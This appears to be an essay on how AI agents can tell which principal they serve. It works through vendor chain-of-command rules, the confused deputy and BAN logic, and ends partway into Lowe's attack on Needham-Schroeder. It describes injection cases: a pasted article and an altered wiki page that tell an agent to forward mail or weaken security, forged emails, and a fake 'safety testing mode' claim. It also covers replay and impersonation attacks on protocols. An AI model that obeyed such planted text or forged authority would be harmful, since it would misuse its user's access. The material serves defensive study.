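# How an AI agent can know which principal it is serving

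## Who an agent's principals are and how they get confused

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can read files, send mail, run code or make payments, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. In computer security, a *principal* is a person, organisation or program that a statement or request can be attributed to. An agent's own principals are the ones it acts for. A human secretary can tell the employer from a stranger by face, voice or handwriting, but a language model receives mostly text, and anyone can write text that names somebody else as its author. Principal confusion occurs when an agent acts on one party's word as if it came from another party or had that other party's authority.

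Suppose Ana has an AI assistant with access to her mail and bank account. One morning it receives four requests for money. Ana types an instruction in her app to pay the plumber €400. Ben, who is in a group chat with Ana and the assistant, asks it to send him €60 for last night's dinner. Someone signing as "Ana" emails to ask for €2,000 to be sent to a new account before noon. A travel company's agent, also a language model, sends a message that Ana has approved €900 for flights. Any of these requests could be honest, and Ben probably did pay for dinner.

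To sort them out, the assistant, or the software around it, needs to establish who sent a message or opened a session (*authentication*) and what that party may have the assistant do (*authorization*). The assistant can be certain that a message came from Ben even though Ben has no authority over Ana's account. Both authentication and authorization normally rest on a *credential*, which is evidence of identity or permission that someone other than the claimant can check. A digital signature made with Ana's secret key qualifies, but her name at the foot of an email doesn't, because anyone can type it.

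Checking credentials at every step would be tedious, so systems group requests into a *session*, a series that they treat as coming from the same party. Ana logs in once, and her app attaches proof of that login to whatever she sends afterwards. In *delegation*, one principal gives another the right to act for it, usually within limits. Ana delegated some of her authority to the assistant when she connected her bank account. She may also have delegated some to the travel agent, up to a certain price, but the assistant's only evidence of that is the travel agent's own message.

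### One stream of text

The application joins these requests into a single sequence with the developer's instructions, the model's earlier replies and any tool output before passing them to the model. Role labels mark the source of each part. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines the input as a list of messages, each with a role. "System" marks text from OpenAI, "developer" text from whoever built the application, "user" the end user's input, "assistant" the model's own output, and "tool" the output of a program such as a web search. The application sets the labels, and the model cannot change them.

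A label of this kind is evidence of which slot a piece of text arrived in, which is weaker than evidence of who sent it. OpenAI describes the user role as also a catch-all for data that an application wants to give the model. Developers can submit any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages the model never produced, so a transcript does not prove what the model wrote earlier. A model that a developer calls through OpenAI's API also cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

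The format has a further gap that matters for Ana. Besides its role and its content, a message can carry a recipient, some settings and a marker for the end of a turn. None of these fields names an individual. In the group chat, Ana's words and Ben's would both arrive as "user" text. The developer can write each speaker's name into the content, but Ben can type a name there as well. (Whether models reliably respect the labels they do get is an experimental question, and a later section takes it up.)

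### Whose instructions count

The large developers publish rules on whom their models should follow. OpenAI revised its rules on October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a reorganisation around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relates, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications inside them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, went through the differences between the old text and the new and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The order that OpenAI set out in October 2025 therefore still describes it:

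1. Root: rules in the Spec itself and in OpenAI's detailed policies, which no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets, and can vary through system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the end user.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can displace.
6. No authority: tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text.

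To apply the order, the model gathers every candidate instruction and gives each the authority of the message or section that contains it. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher one or that a later one at the same level has replaced. It doesn't treat text without authority as an instruction unless someone higher in the order has delegated authority to it. In March 2026, OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks the model to roast him. The model should generally comply, because the Spec's policy against abuse ranks below a user's explicit wish. In OpenAI's second example, a user asks for help with a bomb, and the model should refuse because a hard rule forbids it.

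An agent can therefore judge many claims of identity by where they appear. If someone types "I am the developer" in a user message, the claim has only a user's authority, because text has the authority of the message that contains it. The same goes for claims of special permission. In one of OpenAI's examples, the system message includes a claim that the model is in a "safety testing mode" with all safety policies suspended, but the model should still refuse a request that breaks a root rule.

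Under the October 2025 text, a model that can't tell where an instruction came from should ask before taking any action with serious consequences. In one example, a user pastes in a productivity article that ends with a stray instruction to search the user's mail and forward the results. In another, the user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered. This case is harder because the user did delegate authority to the page. The model can judge the instructions only by their content, and it would be odd for an IT department to want two-factor authentication switched off.

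Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk and prohibits the model from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The revision also moves the section on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz relays the view that this changes little in practice. It might matter somewhat for principal confusion, since anyone whose text the model mistakes for the user's may be able to override some of those controls. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

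Anthropic takes a looser approach. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude. Anthropic names three kinds of principal there: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its programming interface, and the end users. The Decoder describes them as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, but the order is not strict. Users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove, and an operator who gives plainly harmful instructions loses trust. No principal gets unconditional obedience. Lawfare points out that Anthropic wants Claude's core values, with safety first among them, to override users' intentions and even the company's own subsidiary goals and policies.

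The constitution says Claude should assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If text in the user's turn claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, and nothing confirms it, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's trust. Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious, because it would honour that request from a user. A principal's status depends on their role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an operator. Claude should treat shared emails, search results and tool output as information. If an email contains instructions, Claude should take that fact into account, but decide what to do based on what its principals want.

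Ana's four requests fare as follows under the two sets of rules.

| Request | Where the text probably arrives | OpenAI's order | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, in her app | User message | User authority | User |
| Ben, in the group chat | User message | User authority | User or bystander, depending on how the operator set up the chat |
| Email signed "Ana" | Tool output | None | Information |
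| Travel company's agent | Tool output, or a user message if the application relays it that way | None, or user authority | Information, unless the agent occupies the user's role |

Both companies' rules handle the email well, because they give it no authority, whoever wrote it. Ben's instructions are harder to handle. OpenAI's order ranks kinds of source, and within one kind a later instruction replaces an earlier one. If Ana writes "never pay anyone without asking me" and Ben then writes "go ahead and pay me", the ordering alone favours Ben. A sensible model would resist, and OpenAI's instruction to respect the spirit of a request gives it grounds to, but it would then be relying on its own judgement rather than on the ranking. Both documents also assume that the application has labelled each piece of text with the correct kind of source.

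### The confused deputy

The problem remains even when an agent knows exactly who is asking. The standard example comes from "The Confused Deputy", a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy that draws on his experience at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler lived in a system directory called SYSX. The trouble developed in small and reasonable steps:

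1. The compiler let a customer name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX.
3. Customers had no right to write in SYSX. For the statistics to work, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in its own home directory.
4. The company's billing records sat in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
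5. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence for the directory and agreed.
7. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The failure involved no impersonation. The customer was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. It would have refused if the customer had tried to write to BILL directly. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority. The customer who ran it gave it authority over the customer's files, and Tymshare gave it authority over the statistics. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file, so the operating system accepted either. This is a *confused deputy*, a program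 that is led to use its own authority for a party that lacks it.

Patching the compiler to reject the name BILL would protect only that file, and the next sensitive file would need another patch. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. If a customer must supply a capability for the output file, they cannot name BILL as the output, because they have no capability for it.

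Ana's assistant is in the compiler's position because it holds her access to the bank and takes requests from people who lack that access. If it pays Ben because Ben asked, the bank receives a valid instruction from Ana's authorised assistant and has no reason to object. More of these positions arise when agents call other agents and services, a problem covered in the section on tracing authority.

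### Four different errors

An assistant can be fooled about who it is serving in at least four ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

The wrong-speaker error is the most familiar. The assistant sends the €2,000 because it thinks Ana wrote the email, when somebody else did. It has no evidence of who wrote it. The message about flights has the same weakness, since a program other than the travel company's agent may have sent it.

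Now suppose that Ana signs her instructions with a secret key, and someone who kept a copy of last month's order to pay the plumber €400 sends it to her assistant this morning. The signature is valid and the words are hers, so the assistant pays the plumber a second time. Presenting an old message again as if it were new is called *replay*. It can also happen without an attacker, such as when an app loses its connection and resends a request. A rule of following the latest instruction can make the problem worse. If Ana has since cancelled the order, the replayed copy arrives after her cancellation, and an assistant that goes by order of arrival will treat the copy as her latest instruction.

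Wrong-session errors can occur even when the message is current and comes from the right person. Suppose the assistant has asked Ana in her private app whether to release the €900 for flights. Before answering, she writes "yes, go ahead" in the group chat, where Ben has proposed a restaurant. If the software files her reply under the private conversation, the assistant buys the tickets. A server fault can cause a worse error by attaching Ben's request to Ana's session, so that every later step treats him as Ana.

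In the remaining case, the assistant has the speaker, the time and the session right, but the speaker lacks the authority to make the request. Ben's request for €60 is an example if the assistant pays it from Ana's account without her consent, and the Tymshare customer's choice of file was another. The travel agent might be genuine and have Ana's permission to spend up to €500, but still ask for €900. In 2025, OpenAI proposed including such limits in an agent's scope of autonomy, with a record of the tools it may use, a latest time and a maximum cost. Any sub-agents would work within the same scope. Even Ana can lack the authority. If the account is a joint one and the bank requires two signatures for large transfers, her own request for one is not enough, even if she typed it into her own app a moment ago.

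## What a message entitles its receiver to believe: the logic of authentication

The signature on last month's order to pay the plumber entitles Ana's assistant to conclude that she gave the order at some time, but not that she wants the payment today. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) sets out rules, known as BAN logic after its inventors' initials, for deciding which of these conclusions are justified. The rules were designed for authentication protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages that let computers establish who they are communicating with and, usually, agree on a secret key. These protocols may be only four or five messages long, but published ones kept turning out to have flaws.

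If you send Joe a number you have never used before and get back a message he could only have written if he knew that number, you can conclude that his message is newer than yours. If you are sure that only you and Joe know a key, then a message encrypted with it that you didn't write must have come from Joe originally, though someone else may have delivered it, perhaps much later.

An analyst who wants to check a protocol with the logic does the following:

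1. Restate each message as a formula for what its sender conveys by sending it.
2. List the assumptions: who shares a key with whom, who has made up which new numbers, and whom each party trusts about what.
3. After each message, record that the recipient has seen it.
4. Apply the rules to the assumptions and the messages until the beliefs of each party emerge.

If the analyst can't derive the belief that the protocol was meant to produce, they can look for an extra assumption that would let them derive it, and then ask whether anyone should accept that assumption. Much of the logic's practical value comes from finding and judging such assumptions.

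### The vocabulary

In the formulas, $P$ and $Q$ stand for principals, $X$ for a statement and $K$ for a key. For their 1990 journal version, Burrows and colleagues replaced most of the original symbols with English words:

- $P$ *believes* $X$: $P$ is entitled to act as though $X$ is true.
- $P$ *sees* $X$: someone has sent $P$ a message containing $X$, and $P$ can read it, if necessary after decrypting it.
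- $P$ *said* $X$: at some time $P$ sent a message containing $X$, and believed $X$ then.
- $P$ *controls* $X$: $P$ is an authority on $X$, and others should trust $P$ about it.
- *fresh*$(X)$: nobody sent $X$ in any message before the current run of the protocol.
- $P \overset{K}{\leftrightarrow} Q$: $K$ is a good key for $P$ and $Q$ to share, in the sense that nobody will ever discover it except the two of them and principals they trust.
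- $\{X\}_K$: the statement $X$ encrypted with the key $K$.

"Believes" is a technical term here. *Logics of authentication* (Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg, 1994), a textbook treatment, explains that people can believe things without justification, whereas the logic admits only beliefs that are among the assumptions or follow from them by the rules. It also stresses that seeing a message is not the same as believing it, so a principal can read a whole message without being entitled to accept any of it.

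The logic divides time into the present, which starts with the current run of the protocol, and the past, which is everything earlier. A principal's present beliefs last until the end of the run, but past beliefs may no longer hold. For example, a server may have been right last week that a key was secret, but someone may have stolen it since. To show that a message belongs to the present, protocols use a *nonce*, a value created for a single use, such as a random number. A timestamp can do the same job.

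### Three rules

The message-meaning rule settles who said something. The premises stand above the line and the conclusion below it:

$$\frac{P \text{ believes } (Q \overset{K}{\leftrightarrow} P) \qquad P \text{ sees } \{X\}_K}{P \text{ believes } (Q \text{ said } X)}$$

If $P$ believes that it shares the key $K$ with $Q$, and sees $X$ encrypted with $K$, then $P$ may believe that $Q$ once said $X$. The rule applies only if $P$ did not send the message itself, so the logic assumes that every principal can recognise its own messages. A parallel rule covers public-key systems, in which each principal has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. If a message opens with $Q$'s public key, then someone made it with $Q$'s secret key, so $Q$ once said it. Ana's signed order falls under this second rule.

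To get from what $Q$ once said to what $Q$ believes now, $P$ needs evidence of freshness. This is the nonce-verification rule:

$$\frac{P \text{ believes fresh}(X) \qquad P \text{ believes } (Q \text{ said } X)}{P \text{ believes } (Q \text{ believes } X)}$$

This is the only rule that leads from *said* to *believes*. It captures the common practice of challenge and response, in which one side sends a new number and accepts as recent any suitable reply that contains it. Burrows and colleagues observe that the challenge can generally be sent unencrypted, but the response must be encrypted. The rule also assumes that principals are honest, meaning that they believe what they say when they say it.

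So far $P$ knows only what $Q$ thinks. The jurisdiction rule tells $P$ when to think the same:

$$\frac{P \text{ believes } (Q \text{ controls } X) \qquad P \text{ believes } (Q \text{ believes } X)}{P \text{ believes } X}$$

The logic's rules apply only to statements, so Ben's "pay me €60" has to become something like "the assistant should pay Ben €60." Once requests are restated this way, three of the cases from Ana's morning fail at different points.

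| Question | Rule | What the receiver needs | Case that fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who said it? | Message-meaning | A key that only the speaker could have used | The email signed "Ana" |
| Is it recent? | Nonce-verification | Something in the message that is new | Last month's order, sent again |
| Is the speaker an authority on it? | Jurisdiction | Trust in this speaker on this subject | Ben's request, even if Ben certainly sent it today |

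Suppose the travel company's agent signs its message that Ana approved €900, and the message is new. The assistant can then conclude that the travel company's agent believes Ana approved the money. The assistant can conclude that Ana actually approved the money only if that agent is an authority on what Ana has approved, and nobody has established that it is.

Some minor rules cover compound messages. A principal that said a compound message said each part of it, and a principal that sees one sees each part it can decrypt. If one part of a message is fresh, the whole message is fresh. Syverson and Cervesato (2001), in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, warn that people often mistakenly reverse this last rule and assume that every part of a fresh message is fresh, when some parts can be old.

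### The Needham–Schroeder protocol line by line

The logic became well known through its analysis of a protocol that Needham had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Two computers, $A$ and $B$, need to communicate privately but have no key in common. Each shares a long-term key with a trusted server, $S$. $A$'s key is $K_{as}$ and $B$'s is $K_{bs}$. The server generates a new session key, $K_{ab}$, for the conversation, and the protocol has to get it to both computers. $A$ and $B$ also generate nonces, $N_a$ and $N_b$ respectively.

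1. $A \to S$: $A, B, N_a$. In the clear, $A$ tells the server whom it wants to talk to.
2. $S \to A$: $\{N_a, B, K_{ab}, \{K_{ab}, A\}_{K_{bs}}\}_{K_{as}}$. The server returns $A$'s nonce with the new key, plus a sealed certificate that only $B$ can open.
3. $A \to B$: $\{K_{ab}, A\}_{K_{bs}}$. $A$ passes on the certificate.
4. $B \to A$: $\{N_b\}_{K_{ab}}$. $B$ uses the new key to send a challenge.
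5. $A \to B$: $\{N_b - 1\}_{K_{ab}}$. $A$ answers it.

Now comes the restatement. Write $G$ for the statement $A \overset{K_{ab}}{\leftrightarrow} B$, that is, "$K_{ab}$ is a good key for $A$ and $B$". The restated protocol of Burrows and colleagues then reads:

- Message 2, to $A$: $\{N_a,\ G,\ \text{fresh}(G),\ \{G\}_{K_{bs}}\}_{K_{as}}$
- Message 3, to $B$: $\{G\}_{K_{bs}}$
- Message 4, to $A$ from $B$: $\{N_b,\ G\}_{K_{ab}}$
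- Message 5, to $B$ from $A$: $\{N_b,\ G\}_{K_{ab}}$

The restated protocol omits message 1 because it travels in the clear, anyone could have forged it, and the conclusions would be the same if the server had acted unprompted. In message 2, the restated protocol replaces a string of random bits with the statement that they make a good key, and adds a second statement that the key is new. Neither statement appears explicitly in the real message, but both are justified because everyone who knows the protocol knows that the server would not have sent the message unless they were true. The restated protocol also omits the subtraction in message 5, which served only to distinguish $A$'s reply from $B$'s challenge, because it names the sender instead.

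The derivation needs the following assumptions:

- $A$ believes that $K_{as}$ is a good key for talking to $S$, and $B$ believes the same of $K_{bs}$.
- $A$ and $B$ both believe that $S$ controls $G$: they trust the server to produce good keys.
- $A$ believes that $S$ controls fresh$(G)$: it also trusts the server to produce new ones.
- $A$ believes fresh$(N_a)$ and $B$ believes fresh$(N_b)$, because each made up its own nonce.
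- $B$ believes fresh$(G)$.

(The 1989 report lists four more about the server's own beliefs. Syverson and Cervesato leave these out of their version because nothing in the derivation uses them.) Every item but the last is routine for a protocol of this type. The rules then give:

| Line | Conclusion | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ sees $\{N_a, G, \text{fresh}(G), \{G\}_{K_{bs}}\}_{K_{as}}$ | Message 2 arrives |
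| 2 | $A$ believes $S$ said $(N_a, G, \text{fresh}(G))$ | Message-meaning with $K_{as}$, setting aside the sealed certificate |
| 3 | $A$ believes fresh$(N_a, G, \text{fresh}(G))$ | $N_a$ is fresh, so the whole is |
| 4 | $A$ believes $S$ believes $G$ and fresh$(G)$ | Nonce-verification, then taking the parts |
| 5 | $A$ believes $G$ and fresh$(G)$ | Jurisdiction, twice |
| 6 | $B$ sees $\{G\}_{K_{bs}}$ | Message 3 arrives |
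| 7 | $B$ believes $S$ said $G$ | Message-meaning with $K_{bs}$ |
| 8 | $B$ believes $S$ believes $G$ | Nonce-verification, **using the assumption that $B$ believes fresh$(G)$** |
| 9 | $B$ believes $G$ | Jurisdiction |
| 10 | $A$ believes $B$ believes $G$ | Message 4: message-meaning with $K_{ab}$, and freshness from line 5 |
| 11 | $B$ believes $A$ believes $G$ | Message 5: message-meaning with $K_{ab}$, and the freshness of $N_b$ |

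The protocol is meant to establish lines 5 and 9, which state that each side believes it has a good key for talking to the other. Lines 10 and 11 add that each believes the other has the key and has just used it. Coulouris and colleagues doubt that this addition is needed. It shows only that the other party was present at one point in the exchange, and later messages deserve as much suspicion as before.

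Lines 4 and 8 differ because $A$ can tell that the server's reply is new, since it contains $N_a$, which $A$ had just generated. The certificate that reaches $B$ contains nothing that $B$ generated, so $B$ cannot date it. Without the extra assumption, the derivation stops at line 7, where $B$ knows that the server once vouched for this key but not when. Burrows and colleagues call the assumption "dubious" and say that the protocol's designers, one of whom was Needham, did not realise they were making it.

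### A replay through the gap

*Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) had already described an attack that exploits the gap. Session keys are more exposed than long-term keys, and over the years one may leak. An intruder who has an old session key and a recording of the certificate that delivered it can send that certificate to $B$ again. The certificate is genuine, so $B$ accepts the old key as new and believes it is talking to $A$.

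$B$'s challenge in message 4 doesn't catch this, even though it contains a new nonce. $B$ sends the nonce encrypted with $K_{ab}$ and expects the answer encrypted with the same key. The intruder has that key, so a correct answer proves only that somebody with the key is present. The derivation also depends on $K_{ab}$ being good. Burrows and colleagues correctly note that line 11 doesn't use the dubious assumption a second time, but the message-meaning rule at line 11 needs $B$'s belief that $K_{ab}$ is good. That belief is line 9, which was derived from the assumption.

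*Authentication Revisited* (1987), by the protocol's own designers, relates the criticism that an enemy with a compromised session key and a copied authenticator could impersonate the originator of a secure conversation indefinitely. The 1989 report adds a worse case from Bauer, Berson and Feiertag. An intruder who obtains $A$'s long-term key can collect session keys for talking to many other principals, and those session keys remain usable even after $A$ changes the long-term key.

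There are two ways to close the gap. Denning and Sacco put a timestamp in the certificate so that $B$ can reject an old one, which also makes the two-message handshake unnecessary. Kerberos, the login system that MIT built on the Needham–Schroeder design, also used timestamps and added a lifetime for each key. The other way is to let $B$ contribute a nonce before the server issues the certificate. Needham and Schroeder did this in 1987, in a note that appeared next to a paper by Otway and Rees proposing essentially the same protocol. None of the four noticed the similarity, and Burrows and colleagues suggest that this was because they lacked a calculus in which to compare the two protocols.

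The replay had already been known for eight years, but the analysis showed exactly where the argument breaks and which premise would fix it. The logic also revealed new problems. *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Authentication Protocols* (Rubin and Honeyman, 1993), a survey of the field, credits the logic with finding flaws in several well-known protocols, including the X.509 standard, and redundant steps in others.

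A challenge encrypted with a key of unknown age can sometimes show that the key is new. Paulson's *The Descent of BAN* describes the Yahalom protocol, in which $B$ receives a session key with no evidence of its age and, separately, his own nonce encrypted with that key. The protocol keeps this nonce secret throughout, so an intruder with an old session key couldn't produce the second packet. $B$ can therefore infer that the key is new. BAN logic expresses this argument quite easily, but Paulson found it much harder to reproduce in his own method, which models protocols in finer detail.

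### Nessett's objection

Nessett published the best-known criticism in 1990, and Rubin and Honeyman reproduce the exchange that followed. In his example, $A$ chooses a session key and sends it to $B$ encrypted with $A$'s own secret key. Everyone has the matching public key, so anyone can read the message and learn the session key. $B$ answers with a nonce encrypted under the session key. An analyst who assumes at the start that $A$ believes the key is good can still derive that both parties end up believing it is good.

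Nessett took this to show that the logic can reach plainly false conclusions, which he attributed to its having no way to check that private information stays private. In their rejoinder, Burrows, Abadi and Needham blamed the assumption that $A$ believes the key is good, which is unreasonable when $A$ is publishing it. They granted that their formalism doesn't expose the contradiction, but said it "is not beyond the wit of man to notice". Syverson sided with them, arguing that the logic concerns trust and is not meant to establish security. Snekkenes argued that the logic proves only partial correctness, meaning that its conclusions hold if the protocol terminates, and that Nessett's protocol does not terminate under Snekkenes's definition.

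The rejoinder is fair but incomplete. The 1989 report had excluded the unauthorised release of secrets from its scope before anyone complained, and Paulson also thinks the exclusion defensible, since specialists already had ways of investigating leaks. But message-meaning lets $P$ conclude that $Q$ spoke because nobody else could have, which is a claim about everyone else. Rubin and Honeyman point out that the logic can express what a principal believes but not what a principal cannot know. The claim the argument most depends on therefore has to be assumed, and a human reader has to notice when the protocol itself makes it false.

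Human readers do not always notice a protocol's flaws. Burrows and colleagues recommended simplifying the Otway–Rees protocol based on their analysis. According to Paulson, one of these simplifications would have let an intruder impersonate Bob to Alice while Bob was absent. He also observes that a protocol that broadcast the session key unencrypted would pass analysis under their logic, which excludes everything unencrypted.

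The logic also covers only trustworthy participants, so it does not help against a participant who lies. (Lowe's later attack on the public-key version of Needham and Schroeder's protocol, which the next section takes up, involves a dishonest insider.)

### Restating the messages

The rules apply to formulas, so an analyst must first translate the protocol's messages into formulas. Burrows and colleagues suggest that the analyst may read a message as the statement $X$ if its recipient could always deduce that the sender must have believed $X$ when sending it. They warn that messages cannot be translated in isolation, because a message's content depends on the whole protocol.

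Ana's "yes, go ahead" in the group chat shows why this matters. The message is recent, Ana wrote it, and she is allowed to authorise a payment. If the assistant restated her words as "release the €900", all three rules would apply, even though she was agreeing to a restaurant. The rules cannot detect this error because they apply only to the resulting formula.

Woo and Lam, whom Rubin and Honeyman quote, objected to a "potentially large semantic gap" between the original protocol and its restated form. Mao and Boyd complained that no well-understood rule governs the restatement, and that a small change in the assumptions can make a useless protocol look valuable. They proposed a largely mechanical procedure, but Rubin and Honeyman found that part of it still required human judgement.

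Even the example above is open to dispute. In message 4, $B$ sends a random number encrypted with $K_{ab}$. Coulouris and colleagues point out that $A$ has never seen the number and so cannot tell whether it was decrypted correctly, because decrypting any string of bits with any key yields some number. On their reading, $A$ learns nothing from message 4 and line 10 of the derivation fails, although line 11 still holds because $B$ knows what answer to expect. Syverson and van Oorschot also re-examined this protocol in *A Unified Cryptographic Protocol Logic* (1996) and found that the original analysis could lead to inappropriate conclusions in some settings.

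Defenders of BAN logic reply that bad inputs are the analyst's fault. Boyd and Mao presented two unsound protocols that the logic appeared to approve. In *An Alternate Explanation of Two BAN-logic "Failures"*, van Oorschot traced one failure to unfounded trust in a server and the other to an incorrect restatement of the protocol, and he suggested a guideline for avoiding the second kind of error. His explanation clears the rules of blame, but it also means that the analysis is no better than the informal reading it starts from. Coulouris and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their textbook.

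### What the beliefs mean

A further difficulty was saying what a correct proof in the logic established. The 1989 report gave "believes" a thin meaning, in which each principal had a list of formulas and believed whatever was on it. Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, replaced this with a model in which computers send and receive messages, and each computer has a history of its actions and a set of keys. In this model, a formula is true or false at a given moment of a given run, and belief is a limited form of knowledge that can be mistaken.

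Working out the model led them to change the logic in several places, and some of the changes bear directly on the objections. One change is to the definition of a good key. The original definition required the key to be secret, but the new one requires only what the message-meaning rule needs, which is that $P$ and $Q$ are the only ones who encrypt with the key. Keeping the key secret is one way to ensure this. The new definition makes it clearer what goes wrong in Nessett's example, where nothing stops a stranger from encrypting with the key that $A$ has published.

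Abadi and Tuttle also dropped the assumption of honesty. A principal may quite properly forward a message that it doesn't believe, and whether a protocol counts as honest can depend on its surroundings. They introduced a new term, *says*, for having sent something in the present run, and rewrote two of the rules with it:

$$\text{fresh}(X) \wedge (P \text{ said } X) \supset (P \text{ says } X)$$

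$$(P \text{ controls } \varphi) \wedge (P \text{ says } \varphi) \supset \varphi$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\supset$ means "implies", and $\varphi$ is any statement that can be true or false. Freshness now establishes only that the message is recent. The receiver accepts the statement because the speaker has authority over it, and doesn't have to guess what the speaker believes. Restricting $\varphi$ to statements that can be true or false also prevents proofs that a principal "believes" a random number, which the original logic allowed.

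They also added quotation marks to the logic for forwarded messages. A principal that forwards $X$ in quotation marks isn't responsible for its content if it has actually received $X$. If it hasn't, it counts as having said $X$ itself.

Syverson and van Oorschot, in *On Unifying Some Cryptographic Protocol Logics* (1994), combined BAN with three of its successors and gave the result a single semantics, under which true premises cannot yield a false conclusion. They claim that an analyst can also test the initial assumptions against the model instead of just writing them down, and they name Nessett's protocol as a case where this helps. Bleeker and Meertens, in *A semantics for BAN logic*, similarly prove for their own extension that if the principals' initial beliefs are right, their conclusions are right too. Both results depend on the starting assumptions being true. A semantics defines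 what an assumption means and when it would be false, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

The repairs did not catch everything either. *Adding Time to a Logic of Authentication* (Syverson, 1993) presented a protocol with a flaw that neither the original logic nor Abadi and Tuttle's version could express, though both should have been able to. Paulson recalls that Needham himself came to call the logic obsolete. Paulson's answer was that the original paper remains an excellent tutorial on cryptographic protocols, even if the logic is obsolete.

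### A language model's premises

To use the logic as a checklist for an agent that reads text, one asks where the agent could get each premise. Published work on AI agents has borrowed from related theory. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) applies ideas from epistemic logic, the study of knowledge and belief, and objects to treating a tool's output as authoritative because it came from a tool. In BAN's terms, that habit grants jurisdiction to the slot where the output appears. *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) treats an agent's belief as a probabilistic inference from limited evidence and grades the evidence partly by its source. Both papers deal with how far an agent should trust what it reads, while BAN's central rules cover the earlier step of establishing from keys and nonces who sent it and when.

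A language model *sees* its input, since the term requires only that it can read the text and repeat it. But message-meaning also requires $X$ to arrive under a key, and the software has normally done any decryption and signature checking before it passes the plain text to the model. BAN analyses leave cleartext out of their restated protocols because anyone can forge it. By that standard, an analysis would leave out most of what a model reads.

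A model's closest equivalent to a key is the role label, but that identifies a slot in the input, not a person. Many agents can call a program to verify a signature, but the result comes back as more labelled text, and the model has to trust the application to have labelled it correctly.

A less obvious premise is the side condition that each principal recognises its own messages. Computers in a protocol can keep a record of what they sent, but a model may have only the transcript. Developers can write "assistant" messages themselves, so a transcript that shows the model agreeing to a payment doesn't prove that the model agreed to it.

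Freshness is hard to establish for a related reason. To know that a message is fresh, the receiver must know that nobody sent it before the current run. A model without records of earlier sessions has nothing to compare the message with, so last month's order to the plumber looks the same as a new one. A date in the text doesn't help unless something ties it to both the order and the sender. The model could challenge the user to repeat a new number. A correct reply would show that somebody answered after reading the challenge, but if the reply is in plain text, it could have come from anyone able to read and write in the conversation.

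A model is best supplied with premises about jurisdiction. OpenAI's chain of command and Anthropic's constitution consist largely of statements about who controls what, but they don't name anyone. They give authority to the user and leave the application to ensure that the user is Ana. They also contain little about an intermediary such as the travel agent, whose authority would have to come from Ana by delegation. The section on tracing authority explains how a later theory handles this with a "speaks for" relation.

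BAN also assumes that a principal's beliefs remain stable throughout a run. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) argues that one often can't reasonably assume that a deployed language-model agent has stable, well-calibrated beliefs, or trust the probabilities it reports. It proposes keeping the official record of beliefs in the software that routes messages between agents. The agents contribute hypotheses, arguments and evidence, and the router computes the belief update.

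When an agent summarises an email for another agent, it usually puts the content in its own words, without anything like Abadi and Tuttle's quotation marks for forwarded messages. In their logic, the agent has then said it. If the recipient trusts the agent on such matters, it will trust a stranger's claim as the agent's own.

When Ana uses her own app to tell the model to pay the plumber €400, the model itself can supply two premises, that it sees the instruction and that the user is entitled to give it. The model learns that Ana wrote the instruction, and that she wrote it this morning, from the application, which checked her login and delivered the message once.

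## Checking an exchange for replay and impersonation

Before any text reaches a model, Ana's app, her bank and the travel company have usually run authentication protocols with one another. A protocol can pass an analysis in the belief logic and still leave one party wrong about who it is communicating with. The standard example is a second protocol from Needham and Schroeder's 1978 paper, which uses public keys where the first used keys shared with a server. Its flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, until Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how an intruder could use it to impersonate someone else.

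### Lowe's attack

The full protocol has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a server, and Denning and Sacco had already pointed out that an intruder could replay old keys there. Lowe set those four aside and assumed that everyone already has everyone else's public key. Three messages remain:

1. $A \to B$: $\{N_a, A\}_{K_b}$. $A$ sends its name and a new nonce, encrypted so that only $B$ can read them.
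2. $B \to A$: $\{N_a, N_b\}_{K_a}$. $B$ returns $A$'s nonce along with one of its own, encrypted for $A$.
3. $A \to B$: $\{N_b\}_{K_b}$. $A$ returns $B$'s nonce.

The design looks sound. Only $B$ can open message 1, so whoever returns $N_a$ should be $B$. Only $A$ can open message 2, so whoever returns $N_b$ should be $A$.

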